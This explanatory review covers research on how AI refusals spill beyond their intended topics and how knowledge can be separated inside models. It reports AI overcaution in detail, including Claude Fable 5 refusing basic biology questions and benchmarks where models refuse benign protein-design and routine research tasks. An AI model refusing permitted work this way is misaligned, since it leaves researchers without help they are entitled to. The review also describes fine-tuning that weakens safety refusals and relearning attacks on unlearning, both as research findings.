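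The edit for crime also raised refusals in the other categories of a broader benchmark:

| Category of request | Before | After the crime edit | After the edit for that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 76% | 95% | 86% |
| Health | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Legal | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual | 68% | 98% | 98% |

The crime edit did at least as well in every category as the edit made for that category. The harmfulness the categories share seems to have mattered more than their subjects, which fits the finding that refusals for different harms use much of the same mechanism inside a model.

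Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the parts of the model they selected for each category. On average, two selections had 57% of their combined parts in common, whereas two random selections of the same size would share about 11%. Some of this overlap comes from the method, since the researchers used the same stock refusals and acceptances to make every selection. They ran each experiment only once, and the health category appears to contain very few prompts.

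### Pushing a model towards political refusals

Strengthening a model's refusal on one topic can make it refuse everything. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, computed a steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from politically sensitive prompts, mainly about China, and ordinary ones. They added the vector to the model's hidden states at increasing strengths and tested the model on questions about politics around the world and on 100 random general prompts.

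Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political questions. Mild steering raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in general refusals. When the researchers steered the model toward refusing every political question, it also refused most general prompts.

Adding the same vector to every prompt can make a model refuse questions outside the intended topic. Suppose a model refuses when a score passes 1, and that a political question starts at 0.6 and a general one at 0.2. If the vector adds 0.5 to both scores, the model refuses only the political question, but if it adds 0.9, the model refuses both. Real questions vary within each group, so there may be no strength at which the model refuses all the political questions and none of the others.

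The steering vector didn't change the model's weights or its knowledge of politics, so the breakdown at high strength isn't evidence that political facts can't be separated from other facts. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest applying the vector only to suitable prompts, as the conditional steering in SELECT does. Their general prompts were a random sample, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would refuse questions about closely related subjects, such as history or law.

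### When a weakened refusal spreads

Training a model to refuse less in one domain can have the same kind of side effect. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, reduced the refusals of two models with about 7 billion weights, either for cybersecurity or for a broader category that they call safety. They then measured refusals in seven domains. These are the refusal rates for Mistral 7B:

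| Domain | Original model | After weakening cybersecurity refusals | After weakening safety refusals | After weakening safety refusals with retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
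| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 33% |

Weakening cybersecurity refusals had little effect outside cybersecurity and safety. Weakening safety refusals had much wider effects. It reduced refusals by roughly 57 percentage points in cybersecurity, about as much as in safety. In the Qwen model, the same change lowered cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13% and bias refusals from 100% to 62%.

The retained data consisted of refusals from the other domains and some ordinary exchanges. Mushtaq and colleagues say that this data largely restored the lost refusals. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to their original level, but its bias refusals recovered only 17 of the 57 points they had lost. Another training method that used the same kind of retained data restored both.

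Similarity between the model's internal representations of different domains may help explain where refusals weakened. At the fifth layer of Mistral, the direction that represented cybersecurity was most similar to the hidden states for safety prompts, while the direction for safety was similar to the hidden states for all the other domains. The weakening of refusals spread in the same pattern. But this comparison covers only two interventions, and the researchers don't report a correlation coefficient, so it is weak evidence that similarity predicts how much refusals weaken.

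Different kinds of refusal may be easier to separate in larger models. When García-Ferrero and colleagues reversed their steering to remove political refusals, the model with 80 billion weights went from refusing 92% of sensitive questions about China to refusing 24%, but it still refused 99% of harmful requests. In two models with 4 billion weights, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55% and from 98% to 78%. The researchers suggest that the small models represent all refusals in much the same way. The large model also has a different design, so size may not be the only cause.

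The prompts used to compute the vector also made a difference. With the same method but a smaller set of prompts, almost all about China, the large model still refused 47% of the political questions, and its refusals of harmful requests fell to 90%. Adding prompts on mathematics, programming and general conversation to the comparison improved both results, although it didn't improve both for every method tested.

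### Examples from both sides of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues also tried to narrow their model's refusals by adding pairs of similar requests about the same political topic to its training data. The model was supposed to refuse one request in each pair, for example one for targeted propaganda about an election, and answer the other, for example one for facts about that election. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a separate collection of prompts.

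Training on nearby examples reduced false refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, or from about 507 requests to 64. It also reduced refusals of the harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the model answered about 64 more of them.

The model learned to treat most of the paired requests differently, even though the requests in each pair shared a topic and presumably drew on many of the same facts. This suggests that overlapping knowledge does not make spillover unavoidable. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their training sets weren't perfectly matched, so the pairs may not account for the entire improvement. They also used only one model and one random seed.

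The source of the ordinary answers in the training data also matters. In a separate comparison, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when those answers came from an existing dataset, but only 5.2% when the model had written them itself. Training on answers in an unfamiliar style may change the model in ways unrelated to the distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

The need for nearby examples also helps reconcile two results about how the breadth of a target affects spillover. In SELECT, narrow concepts caused more spillover, but in Mushtaq and colleagues' models, the weakening spread furthest from the broad safety category. A narrow concept has close neighbours that are easy to confuse with it, while a broad category of harm overlaps with most other requests that models refuse. In both cases, the training data has to show where the refusal should stop.

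None of these experiments trained a refusal as narrow as one about Ana's mother. The combined concepts in SELECT come closest. No one designed matched pairs for the fine-tuned models that refused half of the related questions.

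## Refusals in biology and cybersecurity

Biology and cybersecurity are where developers most want narrow refusals, because researchers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Ordinary virology and hazardous biology

A common test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published version leaves out operationally sensitive information, so a high score indicates knowledge that might contribute to a weapon but doesn't show that a model could build one. Researchers also ask models ordinary questions, often from MMLU, a general knowledge test with a virology section, to see what else a model loses when it stops answering WMDP questions.

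Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, examined how similarly a model represents hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B to refuse the hazardous questions, then recorded the hidden state just before each answer and plotted these states on a two-dimensional map. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions.

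Refusing every question in that region of the map would block 90% of the hazardous questions and 43% of the ordinary virology questions. But the map keeps only two weighted combinations of the 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, so questions that overlap on it may be well separated in other dimensions.

One version of the model had ordinary refusal training, with harmless exchanges mixed in. It refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. The other version used a method called token inoculation, which also teaches the model the hazardous answers:

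1. The researchers score each sentence in a collection of biology documents by whether its wording is closer to laboratory terms, such as "plasmid", or clinical ones, such as "patient".
2. They train the model further on these documents, with a special marker before each sentence that scores above a threshold (about 40% of them).
3. They fine-tune it on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before each answer, and on 500 of the same questions with refusals and no marker.

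The provider never inserts the marker when serving the public, so the model refuses. With the marker, the model got 80.4% of the WMDP biology questions right, about the same as before training, so the method left the knowledge in place.

Token inoculation reduced the number of refused virology questions from 97 to 33. With ordinary refusal training, the boundary between refused and answered questions ran through the area where the virology and hazardous questions overlapped. In that area, the model was as likely to refuse a virology question as a hazardous question at the same point on the map's main axis. With token inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the hazardous set. At a given point on the axis, the model refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions but at most about a third of the virology questions, so it must have used something other than position on that axis to distinguish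 them.

These are the average scores over three training runs, where the last column combines MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous biology questions correct | Ordinary questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

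RMU comes close to token inoculation here, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse. Without answer options, the RMU model attempted nearly every hazardous question and got 91.2% wrong. A wrong answer can still contain dangerous details, and at least one of three language models acting as judges found actionable hazardous information in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation.

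Lee and colleagues think token inoculation works because the model learns to decide whether to refuse based on the answer it would otherwise give. To test this, they varied the share of hazardous training examples with correct answers from 30% to 100%. Versions that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (rank correlation 0.54). If this holds more widely, removing dangerous knowledge could make it harder for a model to recognise which questions to refuse.

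The experiment doesn't show that a model must learn the hazardous answers in order to refuse selectively. The harmless exchanges in its training data covered general conversation, common sense and school science, but not virology. The model therefore had few examples of closely related questions that it should answer, as may also have been the case in SELECT. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to cybersecurity, they added nearly 3,000 harmless security questions because the model tended to refuse such questions without them. They didn't report a similar test for biology, so it isn't clear how many false refusals would have been prevented by training on answers to ordinary virology questions.

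The method for scoring hazards is also crude. One sentence it marked as hazardous lists the immune cells that control Epstein–Barr virus. Some of the remaining false refusals may therefore come from how the researchers defined hazardous content. A chat version of the model still refused 25.3% of virology questions and 20.4% of general biology questions, but only 0.1% of non-science questions.

### Claude Fable 5

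Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused much more ordinary biology. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint said the model wouldn't answer one user's request, "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said it refused even "hello", and he suspected that the biology in his chat history had caused this. In other cases, the system notified users and redirected them to an older Claude model.

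Anthropic told the newspaper that it had needed to be "overly conservative" to prevent malicious actors from doing highly risky research. In August, Anthropic explained that the broad safeguards had let it release the model while it worked on more precise ones. Waiting for those would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The mechanism Anthropic documents is a classifier, not refusal training. To narrow it, the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that distinguish restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It consulted internal and external experts about the changes. Anthropic updated the classifier on 6 August but still warns on its support page that many requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design will go to another model. It doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

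An independent study from July measured how far the refusals extended. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions through Anthropic's API, the interface that software uses to reach the model. It refused some of the questions in six of them:

| Test | Type of question | Refused |
|---|---|---|
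| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research papers | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 8.0% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text tests. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models all got 215 of these right, so the refusals didn't mainly affect difficult questions. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refusals were on basic science questions from the first stage of the licensing exam. These made up only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered.

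The pattern on RareBench was different. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases without the prompt's description of the model as a clinical decision support system, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. It refused 99.7% of the cases from one source, where severe inherited metabolic disorders were common, but only 48.8% from another, where most of the cases it answered were autoimmune diseases in adults. (The study attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the totals match the second run.) Fable 5 also handled cases with the same diagnosis differently, answering two cases of Marfan syndrome and refusing a third.

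An outsider can't reliably tell which part of the system produced a refusal. Of the 305 refusals on the MedXpertQA text questions, 266 contained no text, which is consistent with a block before the model began to answer. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so those responses appear to have been stopped after the model began to answer. The API listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals across the study, although Anthropic had described a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. The redirect described in the newspaper report may depend on how a user reaches the model.

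Okonkwo and colleagues can't determine whether the documented classifier was blocking far more than its stated targets or an undocumented safeguard was responsible. The classifier is the more likely cause, because Anthropic itself has said that it initially blocked most biology queries.

### Comparing developers' biology refusals

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can refuse risky biology requests without refusing ordinary ones. They define both kinds of request differently.

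*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Many came with data files. One routine task was to provide peptides that bind to a snake toxin, as researchers might design for an antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that only the attached sequence file revealed to be a toxin. The study covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that let it use files and tools.

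*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts. Each set applies the same kind of protein-design task to three targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and one from an organism or toxin in the highest risk category (dual-use). Keeping the task fixed makes it easier to see how the target affects refusal.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts written by experts. Models are supposed to refuse 249 prompts on potentially catastrophic topics for nearly all users, and another 149 on dual-use research for everyone except verified scientists. They are supposed to answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about risky subjects.

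| Benchmark | Ordinary requests refused | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| BioSecBench-Refusal, 16 combinations | 7–74% | 1–62% |
| RefusalBench, 19 models | 0–92% | 0–100% |
| BioTIER, 52 models | 0–24% | 6–96% |

In the table, "risky" means the concealed hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal, the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench and both restricted groups in BioTIER.

Nearly every combination tested in BioSecBench-Refusal refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this mainly to filters that react to the words in a request. The test was deliberately hard on such filters, since the routine tasks often contained alarming terms and the hazardous tasks avoided them. The results still show that a filter can block work on an antitoxin while missing a request to make a toxin.

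In most of these refusals, the provider's filter blocked the request before the model could respond. GPT-5.5, for example, refused only 4% of routine tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok identified somewhat more of the hazards, 14.5% to 19.6% compared with 13%. But filters blocked so many requests that the researchers consider this result preliminary.

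RefusalBench shows how differently developers draw the line. These are the refusal rates for some of the models in its May 2026 test:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 66.7 points |
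| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

The last column measures how well a model distinguishes the benign prompts from the dual-use ones. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, so its high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, but no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

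A large difference isn't necessarily ideal, since the dual-use prompts kept a legitimate research setting. Gemini refused only 17.0% of them but 96.0% of a separate set of 15 explicitly harmful prompts. Gemini could evidently recognise some dangerous requests, so its low refusal rate on the dual-use prompts may reflect a more permissive policy. Llama 3.3 refused only 1.3% of the explicitly harmful prompts, which suggests it had little protection of either kind.

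Weidener and colleagues found that using an Anthropic model greatly increased the odds of a refusal. They attribute this to the whole service users access, rather than specifically to the model's weights. Their judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which is what a small set of standard refusals would produce. Refusal rates also varied by task. For ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of enzyme-design requests but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure.

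In BioTIER, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on restricted prompts, 96.4%, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. The false refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were mostly on topics close to the boundary between harmless and restricted. Overlapping representations should cause false refusals there, but a cautious policy would also block more questions on those topics.

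The same model can look strict on one benchmark and permissive on another. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts but fewer than 30% of the BioTIER prompts it was meant to refuse. It also refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench and at most about 2% of those in BioTIER. The benchmarks differ in their prompts, scoring and, possibly, routes of access, so neither gives a general refusal rate for biology.

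Refusal rates can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. On harmless prompts, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about 2 percentage points.

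Gemini's refusals had also moved from the model's own responses to API blocks, which suggests that Google had added or changed a filter. The improvement therefore probably didn't require a change in how the model stored biological knowledge. It also shows that a developer can block many more risky requests with little effect on harmless ones, at least those in BioTIER.

### Judging a cybersecurity request by its content

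Developers and attackers both have to understand a software vulnerability, whether to fix it or to exploit it. A model that refused all questions about vulnerabilities would therefore withhold information that defenders need.

A policy based on the user's stated purpose is also unreliable. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions. The models refused the one with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, although answering either would let the user do the same things.

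Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content of a request on five dimensions:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is the likely harm from that attack.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the model's response.
- Defensive benefit is how much the response could improve security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests in their normal work.

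A policy can treat cybersecurity requests differently even when they involve overlapping knowledge, because the model would do different things in response. Checking private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and finding security weaknesses in the code contributes a little. Writing a program to exploit those weaknesses contributes much more, and running the program against other people's systems could complete the attack.

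The framework weighs the possible harm from a single answer against the benefit of similar answers to all legitimate users. Linder and colleagues argue that this approach fits cybersecurity, where a small share of attacks causes most of the damage while many defenders benefit a little from each kind of help. Technical complexity can increase both the harm and the benefit, because an expert-level answer could give new abilities to inexperienced attackers and defenders alike.

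Linder and colleagues developed the framework's dimensions by having security experts label example requests, then revising the definitions where similar requests seemed to need different treatment. The framework is a structured form of expert judgement, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Because a user can piece together restricted knowledge from answers that are each permitted, they also recommend additional controls that consider a user's requests together.

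A policy of this kind doesn't require a model to isolate facts. The model could explain a weakness to someone repairing a program and still decline to build an attack that exploits it. Training would have to base the refusal on what the answer would help someone do, which is closer to OpenAI's safe-completions than to a ban on a topic.

### Overlap, thresholds and unknown intent

Of these studies, only Lee and colleagues' experiment looks at overlap inside a model that researchers trained to refuse. Overlap may explain why false refusals remained in that model, but changing the training still removed about two-thirds of them. The benchmark results for commercial models don't separate the effects of overlap from those of filters and company policy.

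False refusals can be common even when a system distinguishes dangerous requests well. If 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for blocking would block fewer harmless requests but let through more dangerous ones. How many false refusals to accept depends on how much harm a missed request could do, so measuring the model's representations cannot settle the question.

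Some requests cannot be classified from their text alone. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same words with no other context, the model computes the same hidden states for both. Training therefore cannot make the model answer one and refuse the other, even if it stores every fact separately.

A developer can reduce this problem by finding out who is asking. Marshall and colleagues' middle tier would give verified scientists answers that the general public couldn't get. In June, Anthropic said it planned to offer biologists and other life scientists models such as Fable 5 without these safeguards. Researchers the developer can't verify would still get the public version's refusals.

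## Separating knowledge during pretraining

Most of the models described so far learned all their subjects with the same weights, and researchers then tried to separate one subject or fact from the rest. The overlap they found could come from the subjects themselves, since virology and vaccine design share many facts, or from ordinary training, which lets every document change every weight. To find out, researchers have changed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

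### Leaving documents out

The simplest change is data filtering, which means removing documents about a subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text on hazardous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist catches documents that contain two or more suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 8% of the documents do.
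2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, rereads those documents and clears the ones it classifies as harmless.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught. A weaker version used the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9%.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it got 50% of the WMDP biology questions right. That score is weak evidence of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. They therefore made two harder tests. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each answer separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability.

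On the first test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the hidden states a trained model produces for hazardous text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

But they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions, so the results don't show whether the filtered models kept the ordinary virology that refusal training blocked in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The filter was also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

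O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could relearn the subject by training them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected after pretraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't bring hazardous knowledge back to the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

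A filtered model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt. Similarly, a model that has never read about Ana's family could name her mother if a user pasted in the family tree.

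### Leaving words out

Removing a whole document also removes its harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version of the filter, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced medical tokens with a placeholder.

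Filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured that loss by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about one-thirtieth of the usual amount after document filtering and less than 1/7,000 after replacing tokens with placeholders. That model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other sciences or the humanities.

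Some of the damage to neighbouring subjects therefore comes from the size of the pieces a filter removes. But medicine is a much larger target than one fact, and the small loss in biology remained even with the finer filter.

### Gradient routing

A model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the removed subject for every user, including a vaccine researcher. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024. This method keeps the documents in the training data and controls which weights they can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

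Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights for the target subject. Normally, the gradient for each batch of text can change every weight. Selective gradient masking restricts this according to the label on the text:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as general | General weights only | General weights only |
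| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule keeps labelled biology out of the general weights. The second trains the general weights to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes whatever they learned. Any biology that the general weights learned from other text stays in the model.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles.

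Deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. The resulting model predicted text on medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the model whose training data excluded only the biology articles. The model could therefore learn chemistry from a chemistry article while learning less of the biology in it. General performance also fell slightly, by about as much as if the model had received 5% less training.

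The model relearned biology slowly. With biology text in the training mix, it and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then lost it through RMU, an unlearning method that Lee and colleagues also tested, needed only 50 steps.

### Mislabelled text

Gradient routing can work even when some documents on the target subject are unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so it could change any weight. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text, so little of what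 the model learned from that text had reached the general weights.

This is probably because the reserved weights learn Spanish early from the labelled stories. When an unlabelled Spanish story appears, the model already relies mostly on those weights to predict it, so training mainly adjusts them. Measurements of the gradients supported this explanation. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest is tiny.

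This result is evidence that overlap is not fixed. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, ordinary training can increase the separation without further instruction. But separating Spanish from English is much easier than separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology, because the two languages share few words and it is obvious which language a sentence is in.

### Modules for several subjects

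Masking one subject gives a developer two versions of a model, one with that subject and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added four small modules to each feed-forward layer of a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code.

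During training on virology text, the model uses the general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module and updates the general weights half the time, so the general weights still learn some virology. On general text, training updates the general weights and also switches on a random module in one batch out of five. Switching on random modules teaches the model to perform well whichever modules are present.

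Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 configurations. With filtering, the developer would have to train 16 models. In most of the tests, at most one module was on. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. An alternative that takes the same amount of training adds a small set of weights for each subject to a model trained on filtered data. It did about as well for single subjects but got worse when the researchers combined the added weights.

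Roland and colleagues score each configuration by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. In a preliminary test on children's stories, where the modules held topics such as alien encounters, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics left on, compared with 0.96 for filtering. With the topic of deadlines switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for filtering. The deadline scores are high because most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline also helps to predict other stories, so neither method can remove it without making the model worse at predicting those stories too.

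Missing labels hurt GRAM less than they hurt filtering, as in the Spanish experiment. When the researchers removed half the labels from the 800-million-weight model's data, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, because with filtering the unlabelled documents stayed in the training data.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell, while the ratio on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Separation therefore became easier with size, at least relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But they point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

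Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't applied GRAM to its production models. The researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they tested relearning with about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

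### Pushing a subject out

Filtering only leaves a model untrained on a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting the filtered text. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of all tokens, and took one gradient ascent step on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps.

The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The first three columns of figures show how much the error in predicting correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model:

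| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

The damage to biology was 35% of the effect on medicine with document filtering and 14% with DETER. Biology and medicine overlap to the same extent in every comparison, so the differences must come from the methods. With the same settings, the damage to biology under DETER was 26% of the effect on medicine in a model with 113 million weights and 15% in one with 521 million. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small model, or one early in training, hasn't yet formed distinct representations of the two subjects, so suppressing one also damages the other.

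Relearning took 2.09 million tokens after DETER. That is about 20 times as many as after filtering, but only about 0.01% as many as were used in pretraining. In a longer attack, DETER lost its advantage over token filtering on the medical questions. These token counts aren't comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested different knowledge in a larger model.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

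If overlap comes from ordinary training, further training might also undo it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mixture-of-experts models that had already learned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through ordinary training. The feed-forward layers in these models consist of many separate blocks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

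Their method, REX, works in three steps:

1. It finds the experts that hazardous text activates more often than general text, copies them, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The router learns to send each kind of text to the right experts.
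3. It deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by less than 3 points. Knowledge that ordinary training had mixed together could therefore still be largely separated. The clean-up was necessary because some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in parts of the model that REX doesn't retrain, such as attention.

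The removal also lasted better than with other methods. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU. But the researchers fine-tuned the REX model with its removable experts attached and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that the fine-tuning revived. Someone who retrained the public model would not have them. The result is therefore better evidence that the removal survives a developer's own later training than that it survives an attack.

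### From subjects to single articles

All of these methods separate whole subjects. NULLs are the closest anyone has come to separating a single fact during pretraining. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) designed them in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* to remove one document at a time. They trained a 1-billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source.

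Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and this set is on only when the model processes that article. Details that appear in only one article tend to end up in that article's set, because training on other articles keeps changing the shared neurons. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons. To remove an article's details, the developer turns off its set.

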